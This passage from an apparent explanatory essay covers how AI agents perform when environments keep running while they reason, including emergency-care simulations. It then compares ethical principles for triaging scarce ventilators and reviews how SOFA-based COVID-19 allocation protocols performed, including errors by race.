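Protos could also run for too long. In some unlucky cases, one more step kept looking worthwhile, but the expected improvement never came and the patient's prospects got worse. Making a case more urgent sometimes even made Protos run longer, because the threshold moved with the bounds and stayed between them. Horvitz and Rutledge added versions that looked two or more steps ahead. These reduce the problem, but planning how long to compute also takes time.

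### Language models in worlds that do not pause

A language model may write thousands of tokens (words or parts of words) before choosing an action, and most tests of AI agents pause the environment while it does so. Wen, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments*, built three games that keep running while the agent reasons. In Freeway, the agent crosses a road through moving traffic. In Snake, it steers a growing snake towards food that soon disappears. In Overcooked, it cooks with a partner who doesn't wait for it. If the agent doesn't choose a move in time, the game keeps it moving in the same direction in Freeway and Snake, and makes it stand still in Overcooked.

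Wen and colleagues measured time in tokens, so that the results would not depend on the speed of the computer. Under low time pressure, the game moved on after every 32,000 tokens, and under high pressure after every 4,000. They compared three designs:

- The *reactive agent* has to choose each move before the game moves on.
- The *planning agent* reasons for as long as it needs and then carries out a series of moves.
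- *AgileThinker* runs two models at once. One plans without interruption, and the other reads the unfinished plan and the latest state of the game shortly before each move is due.

As time pressure rose, the planning agent's average score fell from 0.92 to 0.05, while AgileThinker's fell from 0.90 to 0.58, on a scale where 1 is the best result in any run. The planning agent's reasoning was often good but out of date. In one game of Snake, it was still considering the first position when the snake had reached the third. Time pressure had little effect on the reactive agent, but its score fell from 0.89 in easy games to 0.15 in hard ones, while AgileThinker's fell from 0.88 to 0.50.

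Cutting a planning model's reasoning short did not make it a good reactive agent. When Wen and colleagues forced the planning model to answer when it reached the limit, it scored 0.01, compared with 0.39 for a model that naturally gives short answers. Unfinished reasoning usually produced no usable move.

Even high time pressure in this test was mild compared with an emergency. At the speed Wen and colleagues measured, 4,000 tokens took about three minutes. They also ran the games on a real clock, with six minutes between moves. AgileThinker did best in all three games, but the experiment doesn't show how it would perform with only a few seconds to act.

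Newer models still perform much worse when tasks run at a realistic speed. *Realtime-Bench* (Tang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 50 tasks, such as winning an online auction or dodging obstacles. The highest success rate was 44%. The most reliable model, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in all three attempts on only 36% of tasks.

Tang and colleagues also separated the effect of slow computers from that of long reasoning. Claude Opus 5 completed 70% of the tasks when the world paused, 30% when the model's speed was fixed at 64 tokens a second, and 14% in real time. Faster computers might therefore recover some of the loss, but most of it remained at the fixed speed. More reasoning helped all six models in this comparison when the world paused, but had mixed effects when it didn't.

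People succeeded 72% of the time in the games, compared with 31.7% for the best agent. They acted every 0.87 seconds on average, while the agents took between 2.9 and 11.1 seconds. On the web tasks, however, people succeeded only 7.3% of the time, compared with 52.2% for GPT-6 Astra, probably because they took longer than the model to read the detailed, unfamiliar rules.

### Learning how long to think

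AgileThinker divides the time between its two models in fixed proportions, and the best split differed from game to game. A better agent would think for longer only when it helps. Muppidi, Darwish and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Time to Think*, trained a small network to make this choice. The network uses the current position to set how long a separate planner, which is not a language model, should search through possible future moves. A fast reflex program controls the game in the meantime. The network takes very little time to make each decision.

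The learned choice beat every fixed planning time in all five games. It scored 65% higher than the best fixed time in Tetris, 10.3% higher in Pac-Man and 10.9% higher in Snake. It also won more often in two board games in which each player's clock runs down. Unlike Protos, the network can account for more than the next step because it learns from what happens later in the game.

The network planned longer in Tetris when the board was crowded, and in Snake when there were few safe ways out. In Pac-Man, it planned longest when the nearest ghost was far away and reacted at once when the ghost was close. Extra time helps most when a decision is difficult but not urgent. The hardest emergencies are both difficult and urgent. For example, treating a patient who is bleeding from an unknown place requires careful thought, but the patient can't wait for it.

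Schneider, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in Real-Time*, trained a small language model to manage its own time in Snake and Frogger, a game about crossing traffic. Unlike in the usual training, the game continued while the model reasoned, the model received new observations as it did so, and the game started slowly and gradually sped up.

Averaged over several speeds, the model earned 33% more reward than the best alternative trained without time pressure, and 55% more on tasks it hadn't practised. Schneider and colleagues also distinguished failures caused by a wrong move from failures caused by not acting in time. The table gives the results for an unpractised Frogger task, in which the agent had to cross the road and return.

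| Training | Won, 400 tokens per step | Won, 50 tokens per step | Wrong move, 50 tokens | No move in time, 50 tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Game waits for the agent | 49.2% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Agent must answer within each step | 97.2% | 24.2% | 75.8% | 0% |
| Real-time training | 94.6% | 69.3% | 11.7% | 19.0% |

With a strict time limit, the agent always acted in time but made many more wrong moves. Real-time training kept both missed deadlines and wrong moves fairly rare. But at 400 tokens per step, the time limit worked slightly better, so real-time training, which is more complicated, is useful mainly when time is very short.

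### Doing the slow thinking in advance

An agent can also do its slow thinking before the game starts. *The World Won't Wait* (Pan, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-6.1-sol, which took about 19 seconds to respond, with Jev, a decision model that took about half a second. GPT-6.1-sol did better in five of six types of game when the games paused. When the games kept running, it scored 1.51 out of 100 and Jev scored 13.51. But speed alone wasn't enough, since Open-Jev-2B was slightly faster than Jev and scored only 1.65. No model scored above 16.62.

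Pan and colleagues then used GPT-6.1-sol as a teacher. Between games, it studied Jev's failures, tried other moves from saved positions and wrote short instructions, such as releasing the jump button before jumping again. Jev followed these instructions during the next games without consulting the teacher. The researchers kept new instructions only if they improved the score on a separate set of validation games, and measured final scores on games that had not been used to choose the instructions. After two rounds, Jev's score rose to 24.19. The instructions also raised the average scores of three other models, although one of them got worse at two types of game.

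The practice was essential. When the teacher only read about the failures before writing instructions, Jev scored 13.08, slightly below its starting score. The score rose to 19.35 after one round in which the teacher tried out corrections and Jev tested the draft instructions at full speed.

Triage protocols also rely on slow thinking in advance. START's designers had time to choose the checks, which a responder can apply in half a minute. But the designers couldn't replay a disaster from a saved position to see whether a different check would have saved more people. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that their method may not work where actions are physical or irreversible.

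### From games to emergencies

The games exaggerate how much speed matters in many medical decisions. If survival in septic shock falls by 7.6 percentage points an hour, a 19-second delay lowers it by about 0.04 points. In cardiac arrest, if the patient loses 6% of the remaining chance of survival each minute, the same delay reduces that chance by about 2% of its value. A car travelling at 100 kilometres an hour covers more than 500 metres in 19 seconds. A slow language model might therefore be fast enough to rank patients in a waiting room but too slow to decide when to brake.

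In *Reflex First, Reflect Later*, Zheng, Mao and colleagues (2025) used a situation closer to a rescue, in which a simulated robot tried to save objects from fire, flood or wind. Some objects were worth five times as much as others, and objects lost half their value if damaged and all of it if destroyed. In the fire, GPT-5 saved 73% of the total value when the simulation paused while it thought, but 35% when its thinking time counted. A simple fixed rule with no thinking time also saved 35%.

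A combined design did better. One model wrote an ordered list of objects to save, and the robot started on it while another model checked the robot's choices in the background. If the scene had changed too much since the first model wrote the list, the system made a new one, much as triage staff reassess patients. It saved an average of 44% of the value across the three hazards, compared with 25% for the best ordinary language model. Part of the difference may come from the simulation's rules, which made the ordinary agents stand still while thinking.

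An agent can be fast enough and still treat patients too late because it sees them in the wrong order. In *Asclepius*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) put language-model agents in charge of a simulated emergency department for six-hour shifts. The department had four beds, six nurses and one doctor, and patients could get worse without warning. The standard agent, based on Claude Opus 4.6, scored 4.39 out of 5 for diagnosis, but only 3.34 for timeliness and 2.94 for carrying out critical actions. It gave no specific treatment for their illness to 19% of the patients it had diagnosed correctly.

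The agent also became less careful during the shift. In the first two hours, it discharged or moved on 16% of patients after ordering at most one treatment. In the last two hours, that share rose to 57%. Yuan and colleagues added a library of treatment guidance, a manual that another model improved between shifts, and separate helpers for choosing the next patient, making a diagnosis and checking the treatment. With all of these, the share in the last two hours fell to 12% and the timeliness score rose to 3.79. On patients not used to improve the manual, the gain in critical actions was statistically significant but the gain in timeliness was not.

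Severe cases got slower care than the others, by 1.13 points on the timeliness scale. This gap is hard to interpret because Yuan and colleagues classed cases as severe if they had a low overall rating in the standard agent's run, and slow care may have contributed to that rating. Language models also generated the patients' physical changes and graded the results. But the simulation runs in turns, so the delays reflect the agent's choices more than its thinking speed. The full system took 118 minutes to run for a six-hour shift.

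In an emergency, an agent must also estimate how fast things are getting worse. A game's clock usually runs at a steady speed, which an agent can learn over many attempts. Protos got its rates from an emergency doctor and adjusted them for the patient's blood pressure. Current models may find this hard even with plenty of time. In *Gym-Anything-RT* (2026), GPT-6 Luna solved only 29.8% of real-time tasks when the world paused for it. Pausing also helped on tasks that required reasoning about changes over time but no quick action, which suggests that slow responses are only part of the problem.

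An error in the estimated rate at which the benefit of treatment falls can reverse the decision. Suppose the agent believes that the benefit of treating the patient in the earlier example falls by 0.01 a minute, and a perfect test takes 15 minutes. Waiting has an expected gain of 0.025, against 0.022 for treating at once, so the agent waits. If the benefit falls by 0.02 a minute instead, the expected gain from waiting is only 0.010. The agent could first measure how fast the patient is deteriorating by checking them twice, ten minutes apart, but at the faster rate, the expected gain from treating without a test would have fallen from 0.022 to 0.002 by the second check.

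## The competing principles for deciding who is treated first

A paramedic or program that can estimate survival and choose a good moment to act still needs an aim. The usual aim is to save as many lives as possible, but ethicists have also defended saving the most years of life, helping the worst off and giving everyone an equal chance. Persad, Wertheimer and Emanuel (2009), in *Principles for allocation of scarce medical interventions*, compare eight principles. They call a principle *insufficient* if it leaves out something morally relevant, and *flawed* if it includes something irrelevant, such as wealth. They accept insufficient principles as parts of a good rule, but not flawed ones. They also deny that doctors can avoid the question by appealing to "medical need", because medical knowledge helps doctors estimate how long two patients will live but doesn't establish which of them to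 prefer.

### Two ventilators and four patients

Suppose a hospital has two free ventilators and four patients who each need one, and no more ventilators will arrive in time. All the figures are made up.

| Patient | Age | Occupation | Arrived | Survival without ventilator | Survival with ventilator | Years left if they survive |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Maya | 30 | Accountant | First | 0.30 | 0.70 | 50 |
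| Ruth | 70 | Retired teacher | Second | 0.05 | 0.65 | 15 |
| Paul | 55 | Intensive-care nurse | Third | 0.25 | 0.75 | 24 |
| Leo | 17 | Student with chronic lung disease | Fourth | 0 | 0.20 | 40 |

A ventilator raises Ruth's chance of survival by 0.60, Paul's by 0.50, Maya's by 0.40 and Leo's by 0.20. Multiplying each figure by the years the patient has left gives the expected gain in life-years, which is 20 for Maya, 12 for Paul, 9 for Ruth and 8 for Leo.

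| Principle | Who gets a ventilator | Extra survivors expected | Extra life-years expected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Most lives saved | Ruth and Paul | 1.10 | 21 |
| Most life-years saved | Maya and Paul | 0.90 | 32 |
| Sickest first | Leo and Ruth | 0.80 | 17 |
| Youngest first | Leo and Maya | 0.60 | 28 |
| Usefulness to others | Paul, then no answer | 0.70 to 1.10 | 20 to 32 |
| First come, first served | Maya and Ruth | 1.00 | 29 |
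| Lottery | Any two | 0.85 on average | 24.5 on average |

First come, first served does well here only because of who happened to arrive early. If the four had arrived in the reverse order, Leo and Paul would have got the ventilators, and the expected gain would have been 0.70 survivors.

### Saving the most lives or the most life-years

Saving the most lives gives every life the same value, so doctors don't have to compare one life with another. But it doesn't account for how long people have lived or how long they could still live. Persad and colleagues think it is unclear whether to save one 20-year-old who might live another 60 years or three 70-year-olds who could each live another ten.

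If living longer is good for a person, it seems better to save more years of life, which favours the 20-year-old by 60 years to 30. But a total doesn't show who gets the years. A year for someone who has lived 70 counts the same as a year for someone who would otherwise die at 17, and one more year each for forty people counts the same as forty more years for one person.

Some health systems adjust life-years for quality. Persad and colleagues cite a scale from Britain's National Health Service on which ten years with moderately impaired mobility count as 8.5 years in perfect health. A wheelchair user could therefore lose a ventilator to someone with the same chance of survival and the same number of years left. Yet a person who has adapted to a wheelchair may value another year as much as anyone else.

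Poverty and discrimination make people ill, and a rule based on prognosis can then give them lower priority because of that illness. *COVID-19 double jeopardy* argues that giving priority to those most likely to benefit can deepen such inequalities. The objection is strongest against counting life-years, because a patient with a short life expectancy ranks lower even if they are as likely as anyone else to survive the present illness.

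As in the ambulance example, a hospital that wants to save lives should treat the patients whose chances of survival would improve most with treatment, not those most likely to survive. Choosing Paul and Maya, the two most likely to survive, would give 0.90 extra survivors on average instead of 1.10.

### Helping the worst off

The worst off could be the people with the worst outlook now or the people who have had the least life so far. Treating the sickest first gives priority to the first group. It matches the strong feeling that we should rescue someone who is about to die, and emergency departments work this way. Persad and colleagues argue that it makes sense only when the shortage is temporary, so that staff can save the sickest patient now and the next one later. When livers for transplant are always scarce, giving one to today's sickest patient denies it to someone with a slower disease,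 who may be just as badly off in a year. Some transplant centres have also misrepresented how ill their patients were to get organs for them.

Persad and colleagues conclude that treating the sickest first is flawed whenever doctors can't save everyone. This seems right for transplants, but it isn't an objection to using the principle in an ordinary emergency department, where almost everyone gets treated in the end. Many people also disagree with the conclusion. In *The Fair Allocation of Scarce Medical Resources*, a Jordanian survey by Yousef, Alhalaseh and colleagues (2021), sickest first was the most common choice.

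Putting the youngest first follows the second reading. Leo has had 17 years of life and Ruth 70, so if Leo dies he will have had far less of a good that everyone wants. Applied strictly, though, the principle would put a two-month-old baby ahead of a 20-year-old, and most people think the death of the 20-year-old is worse. It would also give Leo a ventilator however small his chance of survival.

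The usual complaint about giving priority to younger patients is that it discriminates against old people. Persad and colleagues answer that age is unlike race or sex because everyone passes through every age, so today's 65-year-olds were once 25. That answer works best when the rule applies throughout people's lives, so that they give up priority in old age in return for having had it when young. If nobody was rationing ventilators when Ruth was 25, she would be giving up priority now without having had it then.

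### Usefulness, arrival and chance

The argument for giving a nurse priority is that he will save other people if he recovers, not that his life is worth more. Priority might also encourage staff to keep coming to work during an epidemic. But a nurse who is ill enough to need a ventilator may not recover before the crisis ends. This is one reason against priority for health workers in a Canadian protocol described in *Simulating crisis triage*.

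Deciding who counts as useful is also hard. A Pennsylvania protocol in the same comparison includes grocery workers and bus drivers who face a high risk of infection. In the 1960s, a committee in Seattle considered social worth when it chose patients for scarce dialysis machines, and critics attacked its preference for parents and churchgoers.

A related principle, *reciprocity*, gives priority to people who have made past sacrifices. Paul might have a claim if he caught the disease at work, even if he would never nurse again. Persad and colleagues accept such claims mainly from people whose sacrifices were serious and irreplaceable, such as past organ donors.

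First come, first served needs almost no administration, and doctors never have to take a ventilator from one patient to give it to another. The American Thoracic Society has defended it as a "natural lottery". But arrival times are not random, because people who are well informed, own a car and can leave work or children at short notice tend to arrive earlier. Persad and colleagues therefore class the principle as flawed in practice.

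A real lottery doesn't have this bias. It is also quick, hard to corrupt and requires little information about patients. But it gives the same chance to someone who could gain 40 years of life as to someone who could gain four months. Persad and colleagues would use it to choose between patients whose claims are roughly equal.

### Do the numbers count?

In the ventilator case, a lottery saves 0.25 fewer people on average than choosing Ruth and Paul. *Should the Numbers Count?* (Taurek, 1977) argues that this is no reason to reject the lottery. Suppose six people will die without a drug. One of them, David, needs the whole supply, while the other five need only a fifth each. Most people would save the five, but Taurek would flip a coin, even if the choice were between David and fifty people.

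In one of his arguments, Taurek says that if David owned the drug, he could keep it without wronging anyone. Taurek thinks that someone else may do for David what David may do for himself, and concludes that nobody with the drug has a duty to give it to the five.

Taurek's other argument is that different people's losses cannot be added together. If the five die, each loses a life, and David would lose just as much if he died. Nobody suffers a loss five times as great, just as many people's minor headaches do not give anyone a migraine. Taurek concludes that equal concern for all six means giving each an equal chance of being saved.

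In *Innumerate Ethics* (1978), Parfit rejects both arguments. David may keep the drug because it would save his own life, and a stranger who holds the drug can't give that reason. Taurek's premise also allows a bystander to save one stranger's arm rather than another stranger's life, which Taurek accepts but few other people would.

Parfit points out that one person can sensibly judge fifty minor headaches to be worse than a single migraine. She never feels all fifty at once, but we understand what it means to say that she suffers more in total. If we can add up one person's pains at different times, Parfit sees no reason why we can't add up pains in different people. He writes, "Each counts for one. That is why more count for more," so equal concern for each person leads to saving the larger group.

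*Ethical heuristics for pandemic allocation of ventilators across hospitals* quotes the philosopher Frances Kamm, who adds that someone who flips a coin to choose between saving one person and saving five would do the same with one person on each side, so the other four make no difference to the decision. Taurek could answer that each of the four still gets a half chance of living. The two sides therefore disagree about whether equality requires giving each life the same weight or each person the same chance.

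Hospitals write triage rules before anyone knows who will fall ill, which strengthens the case for saving the larger group. If the six people had to choose a rule before learning who needed the whole dose, that rule would give each of them a five-in-six chance of being saved, while a coin toss would give each a one-in-two chance. David could still object once he knows that he needs the whole dose, but he would have had a reason to agree to the rule earlier.

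### Fairness and weighted lotteries

The philosopher John Broome thinks that Taurek's coin is fair but that we should save the five anyway. His 1990 paper "Fairness" argues that fairness means satisfying people's claims in proportion to their strength. As *Treating Broome Fairly* explains, equal treatment can then be perfectly fair even if nobody gets anything. If the four patients had equal claims, a hospital that left both ventilators in a cupboard would be perfectly fair to them, so fairness can't be all that matters.

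When people can't share something, a lottery can at least give each of them a chance of getting it. Broome (1998), in *Kamm on fairness*, concludes that tossing a coin is the only fair way to choose between saving five people and saving one, but that the good of saving the five outweighs the unfairness. Parfit also sees some value in the coin toss but thinks the extra lives saved outweigh it.

If some claims are stronger than others, Broome's theory calls for a weighted lottery. Suppose the strength of a claim is how much the ventilator raises the patient's chance of survival. With two ventilators, Ruth would have a 71% chance of getting one, Paul 59%, Maya 47% and Leo 24%. The expected gain is 0.95 survivors, compared with 0.85 for an equal lottery and 1.10 for choosing Ruth and Paul directly. Critics say that nobody could work out the correct weights in practice. Sharadin (2016) tries to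 answer this objection in *Fairness and the Strengths of Agents' Claims*.

Approximate weights may be good enough. *Weighted Lottery to Equitably Allocate Scarce Supply of COVID-19 Monoclonal Antibody* (2023) describes a large American health system's lottery that favoured people from disadvantaged neighbourhoods. It allocated more of the drug to Black patients than an unweighted lottery would have, but Black patients who won a dose were less likely than other winners to receive it.

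### The complete lives system

Persad and colleagues think no single principle is enough and propose combining several. Their *complete lives system* gives priority to younger people who haven't yet had a complete life. It also considers prognosis and the number of lives saved, and uses lotteries to choose between roughly equal patients. In a public health emergency, it also considers patients' usefulness. It leaves out sickest first and first come, first served.

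Persad and colleagues give the highest priority to people between the ages of about 15 and 40, and lower priority to the very young and the old. They rank adolescents above infants because adolescents have already received years of care and education and have plans that only a longer life can fulfil. They would rank a poor adolescent equally with a rich one, even though more has been spent on the rich one.

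Maya would almost certainly get a ventilator under this system. The second ventilator is harder to assign. Leo is in the favoured age group, but he will probably die even with treatment. Paul is past the favoured ages but has a good prognosis, and his job would raise his priority in an epidemic. Persad and colleagues describe the system as a framework, not an algorithm, and they don't say how to weigh age against prognosis, so a hospital that adopted it would have to choose those weights itself.

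### Exclusions, points and tie-breakers

Hospitals usually combine principles in steps. They may first apply exclusion criteria, which remove patients with a very poor outlook from the queue or move them to the back. They then score the remaining patients and use another rule to break ties.

Most scores start from the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA), which rates failure in six organ systems and gives a total score from 0 to 24. *Assessment of a Crisis Standards of Care Scoring System for Resource Prioritization* explains that protocols generally use SOFA to estimate short-term survival, and life expectancy or other illnesses to estimate longer-term survival. These protocols therefore combine the principles of saving lives and saving life-years.

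*Winning the Lottery* (2025) compares six American protocols. All of them use SOFA, but New York's counts a score above 11 as a poor prognosis, while a Maryland protocol sets the limit at 14. A patient who scores 13 is therefore above New York's limit but below Maryland's. New York's guidelines consider only the likelihood of survival and reject advanced age and occupation as criteria, according to *Clinical and Ethical Considerations in Allocation of Ventilators in an Influenza Pandemic*.

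The University of Pittsburgh's protocol, which follows a model by the doctors Douglas White and Bernard Lo, has no exclusion criteria and uses age and occupation only to break ties. Under a similar score, each of the four patients would get one to four points for organ failure, plus two for a major long-term illness or four for a severe one, and the patient with the lowest total would be treated first. Maya would have one point, Paul and Ruth would have two each, and Leo would have six (four for organ failure and two for his lung disease).

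Maya gets the first ventilator because her organs are working best, although Ruth or Paul would benefit more from it. Adding two points for Leo's illness also equates it with a certain amount of organ failure, and no medical fact makes two the right number.

Paul and Ruth are tied because the score puts patients with different prospects into the same broad band. Paul is treated first if the tie-breaker is youth or health work, and Ruth is if it is arrival time. *Variation in Ventilator Allocation Guidelines by US State* (2020) found that six states used youth as the first tie-breaker, five suggested considering first come, first served, and two gave priority to health workers and other essential staff. A tie-breaker that looks like a minor detail can therefore determine who lives, and this happens more often with broader bands because they produce more ties.

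Tie-breakers can also conflict. If a 30-year-old accountant ties with a 55-year-old nurse, age favours the accountant and occupation favours the nurse. *Fair Allocation of Vaccines, Ventilators and Antiviral Treatments* (Pathak, Sönmez and colleagues, 2020) points out that the Pittsburgh guideline lists both tie-breakers but gives no instructions on how to use them.

### Reserving part of the supply

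New York and Minnesota considered giving essential workers priority but rejected the idea, largely because those workers might have taken every ventilator. Pathak and colleagues, who are economists, attribute this problem to using a single ranking for all the ventilators. A single ranking also can't implement a goal for the recipients as a group, such as giving at least 40% of ventilators to women and at least 40% to men, because whether one more woman should get a ventilator depends on who else has one.

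They propose a *reserve system*, which divides the supply into categories with different rules. A hospital might hold some ventilators for health workers and leave the rest open to everyone. A nurse can then qualify in both categories. She gets the same treatment either way, but the category her ventilator comes from can affect which other patients get one, so the order in which staff fill the categories matters.

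Suppose there are ten ventilators and 20 patients, whom doctors have ranked by expected benefit. Eight of them are health workers, who rank 2nd, 4th, 6th, 9th, 12th, 14th, 17th and 19th. The hospital reserves four ventilators for health workers and leaves six open.

If staff fill the reserve first, its four ventilators go to the health workers ranked 2, 4, 6 and 9. The six open ventilators then go to the highest-ranked remaining patients, who are 1, 3, 5, 7, 8 and 10. If staff fill the open category first, its six ventilators go to patients 1 to 6, three of whom are health workers. The reserve then goes to the next four health workers, who rank 9, 12, 14 and 17.

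| Rule | Health workers treated | Others treated | Ranks of those treated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One list, no special priority | 4 | 6 | 1 to 10 |
| Reserve of four, filled first | 4 | 6 | 1 to 10 |
| Reserve of four, filled last | 7 | 3 | 1 to 6, 9, 12, 14, 17 |
| All health workers first | 8 | 2 | 1 to 4, 6, 9, 12, 14, 17, 19 |

The reserve has no effect when staff fill it first, which Pathak and colleagues call a "minimum guarantee", because four health workers would have got ventilators anyway. Filling the reserve last, which they call "over and above", gives health workers almost as much as absolute priority would. Patients 12, 14 and 17 then get ventilators instead of patients 7, 8 and 10. A hospital could announce "40% for health workers" without anyone noticing that it had not chosen between these outcomes. Pathak and colleagues say that similar misunderstandings have affected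 the allocation of school places in Boston and American work visas.

Reserves don't settle which principle is right, and the hospital still has to decide how large each share should be and how to rank patients within it. But it can give some weight to a principle without letting it determine every case. It could allocate one share by lottery, so that patients with a poor prognosis still have some chance of being treated.

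The results are also easy to check. Each category has a cut-off, which is the lowest-ranked patient who got one of its ventilators. When staff fill the open category first, its cut-off is rank 6, so patient 7 can see why she missed out. Pathak and colleagues prove that cut-offs can describe an allocation exactly when it meets three conditions:

- Nobody gets a ventilator from a category they aren't eligible for.
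- No ventilator stands idle while an eligible patient goes without.
- Nobody goes without while a patient with lower priority in some category gets one of its ventilators.

### Agreeing on a procedure instead

The public doesn't favour a single principle. In Cookson and Dolan's *Principles of justice in health care rationing*, people in discussion groups supported a mixture of need, total benefit and equality. In the experiments in *Public attitudes toward allocating scarce resources in the COVID-19 pandemic*, people generally favoured maximising benefit and helping the worst off, and disagreed with egalitarian rules and with priority for useful people. Participants in the public forums in *Influence of Community and Culture in the Ethical Allocation* found a lottery the least acceptable of six principles, although some philosophers consider it the fairest.

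One response is to look for a fair way of choosing the rule. The philosopher Norman Daniels and the psychiatrist James Sabin developed the best-known version, which they call "accountability for reasonableness". The people in charge must publish the rule and the reasons for it. People who want to cooperate on fair terms must be able to accept those reasons as relevant, even if they would have decided differently. Patients must be able to appeal, the rule must be open to revision, and someone must enforce these conditions. Ruth might still think that age shouldn't count, but she would know why it did and would have had a chance to challenge it.

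A public rule also makes it harder for staff to change the criteria quietly. Persad and colleagues describe how American transplant programmes kept old or very ill people off waiting lists that were supposedly first come, first served. These programmes were taking prognosis into account without saying so, so patients couldn't contest its use.

Persad and colleagues agree that an allocation system must be understandable and open to public discussion, but deny that a fair procedure is enough to make its results just. If the Seattle committee had published its preference for churchgoers, held hearings and heard appeals, the preference would still have been wrong. Daniels and Sabin try to exclude such rules by requiring relevant reasons, but people then have to agree on what counts as relevant, which was part of the original dispute.

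Lack of time limits what an appeal can settle. A second doctor can check within minutes whether someone added up Paul's points correctly, but an argument over whether life-years should count at all could take months, so the public needs a chance to have it before the ventilators run out.

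## How allocation rules fared in the pandemic and in court

When COVID-19 reached the United States in early 2020, states and hospitals had little time for public debate. Most of their ventilator rules ranked patients mainly by SOFA, a score that measures organ failure. SOFA predicted deaths from COVID-19 poorly. Disability groups challenged several of the rules in the first weeks of the pandemic. In Germany, a dispute over similar rules reached the Constitutional Court twice.

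### Why the rules relied on SOFA

A European working group created SOFA in 1994 to describe how sick sepsis patients in intensive care were, according to *SOFA score performs worse than age for predicting mortality*. Each organ system (lungs, blood clotting, liver, circulation, brain and kidneys) gets 0 to 4 points, based on the worst readings of the past 24 hours. Researchers later used the total to predict who would die. Of 26 COVID-19 ventilator policies surveyed, 20 used SOFA.

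SOFA is practical for triage because intensive-care staff already take most of the readings, two doctors with the same results should get the same total, and a computer can do the sum. *Investigating ethical tradeoffs in crisis standards of care* (Herington, Shand and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that the University of Rochester's hospitals in New York State built to collect the data for every inpatient every 30 minutes. The system counted missing readings as normal, so an untested patient could look healthier than they were.

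A total built from blood tests also seems to keep opinions about the value of a patient's life out of the decision.

### How well SOFA predicted deaths

A ventilator rule has to choose between people who all need a ventilator, and SOFA did this poorly in COVID-19. *COVID-19 Time of Intubation Mortality Evaluation (C-TIME)*, which proposes another score, cites a result of 0.59 for SOFA data collected 48 hours before patients went on a ventilator, slightly better than a coin toss (0.5). *Development and Internal Validation of a New Prognostic Model* reports that SOFA did worse than age alone in 15,112 patients from 86 American centres. It cites Raschke and colleagues, who argued that severe COVID-19 is mostly a failure of one organ system, the lungs. If so, a score that adds up six systems does little to distinguish one patient from another.

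Some studies found much better results. *Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA) Score and Mortality Prediction* reports 0.883 for 320 patients at Henry Ford Hospital. But only 111 of them went on a ventilator, so the score was probably separating moderately ill patients from very ill ones, which is easier. *Serial SOFA‐score trends in ICU‐admitted COVID‐19 patients as predictor of 28‐day mortality* found 0.57 for the first score in intensive care and 0.77 for the average over the whole stay. A triage officer can't use that average, because most of the readings come after the decision.

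Hermsen, Lyons and colleagues (2025) reported the most detailed test in *Age and Saving Lives in Crisis Standards of Care*. They studied 7,660 patients who needed life support at 22 hospitals in the American Midwest between March 2020 and March 2022, and sampled the records so that 90% of admissions were COVID-positive. They fitted their models on 12 hospitals and tested them on the other ten, where SOFA scored 0.54 and SOFA with age scored 0.62, which is better but still weak.

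SOFA's errors depended heavily on age. Among patients under 40, the death rate predicted from SOFA scores was 13%, but only 5% died. Among those over 80, the predicted rate was 14%, but 31% died. In the hospitals used to fit the models, an extra ten years of age raised the risk of death as much as an extra 2.6 SOFA points.

Grouping scores into broad bands made the predictions worse. New York's guidelines put everyone with a score of 7 or less in the top tier and break ties by lottery. In the ten test hospitals, 77% of cases fell in that tier, and the predictions from New York's bands scored 0.51. If there were enough ventilators for half of the patients, all the ventilators would be allocated by lottery within the top tier, and each patient in it would have about a 65% chance of getting one.

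### Errors by race

*Accuracy of the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment Score for In-Hospital Mortality* (Miller, Han and colleagues, 2021) examined 95,549 intensive-care patients. Black patients died less often than White patients with the same SOFA score, so a rule based on SOFA would have given Black patients too low a priority. A study of 166,751 patients from before the pandemic, summarised in *The Impact of Black Race on Pneumonia Severity Scoring Systems*, found that SOFA and two other scores consistently overestimated deaths among Black and Hispanic patients.

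*Performance of intensive care unit severity scoring systems across different ethnicities* found that predictions were more accurate for the sickest patients, those with SOFA scores of 12 or above. Few patients score that high, so most choices under a ventilator rule would fall in the range where the racial error is larger.

Part of the cause is probably creatinine, a waste product in the blood that SOFA uses to score kidney function. A high level can come from current kidney failure or from years of kidney disease, and SOFA gives the same points for both. Long-term kidney disease is more common among Black Americans.

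Age also explains some of the error, because Black patients tend to become critically ill younger and SOFA doesn't include age. But adding age didn't remove the gap. In Hermsen and colleagues' test hospitals, 12.0% of life-support episodes among Black patients ended in death or a move to hospice care, while SOFA predicted 13.6% and SOFA with age predicted 13.4%. For Hispanic patients, the actual figure was 8.9%, while SOFA predicted 13.2% and SOFA with age predicted 11.9%.

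A revised score, SOFA-2, appears to perform more evenly across racial groups. *Evaluation of SOFA-2 Score Performance Across Demographic Subgroups* reports performance values from 0.74 for Asian patients to 0.79 for Black patients, with no statistically significant differences from White patients. However, 14.3% of the patients had no recorded race, and a check for racial bias can easily miss this group. These patients died about twice as often as patients overall, and SOFA-2 underestimated their risk.

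### Whom each protocol would have saved

Herington and colleagues simulated six ways of allocating ventilators, using records of 3,707 admissions in which patients went on a ventilator in Rochester between April 2020 and May 2021. In reality, 72.6% of these patients survived. In the main simulation, which had one ventilator for every two patients, the researchers repeatedly paired patients at random, gave the ventilator to the one the protocol ranked higher, and assumed the other died.

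| Protocol | Extra survivors per 1,000 patients, compared with a lottery | Black patients who got a ventilator | White patients who got a ventilator |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Youngest ten-year age band first | 29.1 | 60% | 47% |
| Colorado, 2020 (SOFA, other illnesses and age) | 26.3 | 57% | 48% |
| Lowest SOFA score first | 16.7 | 52% | 50% |
| New York, 2015 (SOFA in three bands) | 13.1 | 50% | 50% |
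| Maryland, 2021 (SOFA bands and severe illness) | 8.5 | 51% | 50% |

Allocating ventilators with perfect foresight would have saved only about 100 more people per 1,000 than a lottery, because in some pairs both patients would have survived with a ventilator and in others neither would. The best protocol achieved less than a third of that gain, and Maryland's less than a tenth. Herington and colleagues' *Correction* (2024), which replaces wrongly uploaded graphs, shows that the protocols differed most at about this level of shortage and less with many more or many fewer ventilators.

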